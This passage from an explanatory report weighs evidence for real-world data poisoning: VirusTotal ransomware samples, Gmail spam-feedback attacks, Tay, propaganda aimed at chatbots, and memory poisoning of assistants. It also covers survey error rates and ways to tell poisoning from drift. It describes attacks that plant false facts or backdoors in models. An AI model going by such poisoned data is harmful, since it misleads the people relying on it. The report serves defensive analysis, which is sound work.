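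One of their illustrations overstates the attacker's difficulty, though. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance that the server picks one particular device five times in a row. If the attacker controls ten of the 100 devices, the chance that all five rounds include at least one of them is about 13%.

### VirusTotal, Gmail and Tay

Three cases are often cited as evidence that poisoning happens outside the laboratory, but some prove much more than others.

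VirusTotal is a platform where people upload suspicious files and antivirus companies share their verdicts. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and somebody had produced the variants with metame, a program that rewrites a file's code. Several antivirus vendors classified the files as that ransomware even though most of the files wouldn't run, according to Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the case record.

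The shared compile time and the traces of metame are good evidence that somebody made the files deliberately. According to the record, the samples also poisoned the vendors' training data. But a clean model might also label a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware, because the files look so similar. Showing poisoning would require evidence that the vendors' retrained models made new mistakes on other files, and the record contains no reports of missed ransomware or blocked legitimate programs. In another version of the record, also on Hack Liberty, the source is listed as "None".

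Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since hidden small malicious patterns in harmless Android apps, causing antivirus products to label the apps as malware. Those false labels could then corrupt any detector trained on them. This shows how such an attack could do harm, but it was a demonstration by researchers rather than a real attack.

Bursztein (2018), a Google insider, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers corrupted the users' feedback, but Bursztein doesn't say that the filter got worse or that more spam reached anyone.

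In the SpamBayes experiment, 101 messages were enough to ruin a filter. Gmail, by contrast, combines several classifiers with a system that rates senders' reputations, so a spammer who poisons one part still has to get past the others. The attempts to poison Gmail's filter show that criminals thought it worth the effort, but not whether they gained from it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay clearly caused harm by publishing racist and sexist messages, but it is unclear whether it had learned them. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations, but also that it would repeat anything a user told it to repeat, which involves no learning. To find out whether Tay had learned the abuse, somebody would have needed to start a fresh conversation without hostile prompts and see whether the abuse came back.

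### Newer claims

Public reports up to October 2026 add more possible cases of data poisoning, but most are vendor claims, demonstrations or attacks of a different type. The security company Trend Micro says it submitted a case to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted model. It also says it found 1,453 AI models in online software registries, many of them with exploitable weaknesses. Replacing a finished model in such a registry is what NIST calls model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the training data stay the same.

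ExecutiveGov reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots cite the network's pages. These citations don't prove that the chatbots' training data are poisoned, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training data.

IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* covers attacks that plant false facts in an AI assistant's stored memory. These attacks also do not alter the training data. An expert quoted in the article says that mainly researchers, rather than criminals, have used the technique so far.

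None of these is a confirmed case in which poisoned training data made a security detector miss an intrusion or a login system admit an impostor.

### What organisations report

Some surveys suggest that poisoning is common. In one commissioned by IO, a company that sells security compliance software, 26% of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says that people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

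A survey makes errors much as a detector does. Suppose a share *p* of organisations really suffered an attack, a share *d* of those noticed, and a share *f* of the others wrongly believe that they did. Then:

- share reporting an attack = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 26% of organisations report poisoning, the share actually poisoned (*p*) could be 1%, with about a quarter of the rest reporting it by mistake, or 78%, with a third of them noticing and nobody mistaken. The figure is therefore of very little use for estimating *p* without some idea of *d*, the share of poisoned organisations that notice, and *f*, the share of unpoisoned organisations that report poisoning by mistake.

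There is reason to think that *f* isn't small. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Respondents mixed up deliberate attacks with ordinary failures, and only 28.7% claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The survey found poisoning and evasion in practice, but less often than conventional security incidents. Respondents who considered an attack irrelevant often said that the way they used the model made it infeasible.

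IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations it studied had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Poisoning is only one way to attack a model, so the figure may include other attacks. It also isn't a rate for organisations in general, because all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*.

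Confirmed cases in the field are rare compared with laboratory demonstrations. One good explanation is that attackers have easier ways to make money. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a criminal team able to control thousands of phones could use them to steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead of poisoning a model.

The other is that victims don't notice, or don't tell anyone. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models and respond to them. More recently, ISACA, an association of security professionals, found that 35% of European organisations couldn't say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. That question was about attackers who use AI, but organisations that can't answer it probably couldn't tell whether their models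 had been poisoned either.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the number of reports doesn't show how much each contributes. Auditing a random sample of deployed models would help. If 300 audits found no poisoned models, the true share would probably be below 1%, assuming that audits always detect poisoning. The audits available today miss many poisoned models. If they missed half, 600 audits would be needed to reach the same conclusion.

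### Telling poisoning from drift and faulty data

An operator who suspects poisoning needs several measurements:

- the results of the old and new versions of the model on the same trusted events, some old and some recent
- the normal variation between models trained on the same data
- the source, contributor and date of every training record
- the effect of retraining without the suspect records
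- access logs and other traces of whoever added those records

Comparing versions of a detector distinguishes drift from bad training data. The table shows invented figures for the share of attacks caught by a detector retrained in June.

| Trusted events from | Drift: old version | Drift: new version | Bad data: old version | Bad data: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
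| June | 80% | 93% | 94% | 69% |

Under drift, the old version has become less accurate and retraining helps, whereas with bad training data, the old version still works and the new one is worse on both sets. A programming error in the update would produce the same results as bad data, so the operator should also run the new training program on the old data. If the resulting model works well, the problem is in the June data.

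Bursztein recommends making such comparisons before release, for example by running the new classifier silently on live traffic alongside the old one. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly, though neither check is likely to reveal a backdoor.

The next step is to find the records responsible. Suppose 200 of the June records came from one supplier. The detector catches 93% of attacks when retrained without them, but still only 70% when retrained without 200 other records chosen at random. If repeated training on the same data changes the result by no more than two percentage points, the supplier's records almost certainly caused the failure.

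This works best when the poison comes from few sources. Limiting each user's contribution, another of Bursztein's recommendations, reduces the damage but may encourage attackers to use more accounts. If 20 accounts send 50 false reports each, a limit of five per account cuts the total from 1,000 to 100. To send 1,000 again, the attacker needs 200 accounts, which are harder to detect individually but may share a creation date or network address.

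Even then, the operator has shown only that the records caused the damage. A careless export could have produced the same 200 records, so proving poisoning requires evidence of what people did. An unexplained login to the archive would help, as would the kind of traces that McAfee found in the ransomware samples. The pattern of errors is weaker evidence. A badly calibrated sensor usually distorts all its readings, while poison may hide just one attack, but an accidental labelling error can also hide a single attack.

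In federated learning, much of this evidence is missing by design. The server never receives the devices' data, so its operator can't inspect suspect records. Some systems also encrypt each device's model update so that the server can read only the sum of the updates, which prevents the operator from recalculating the model without one device's contribution. The operator may not know that anything is wrong. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may assume that a poisoned result of 78% to 82% is the best achievable.
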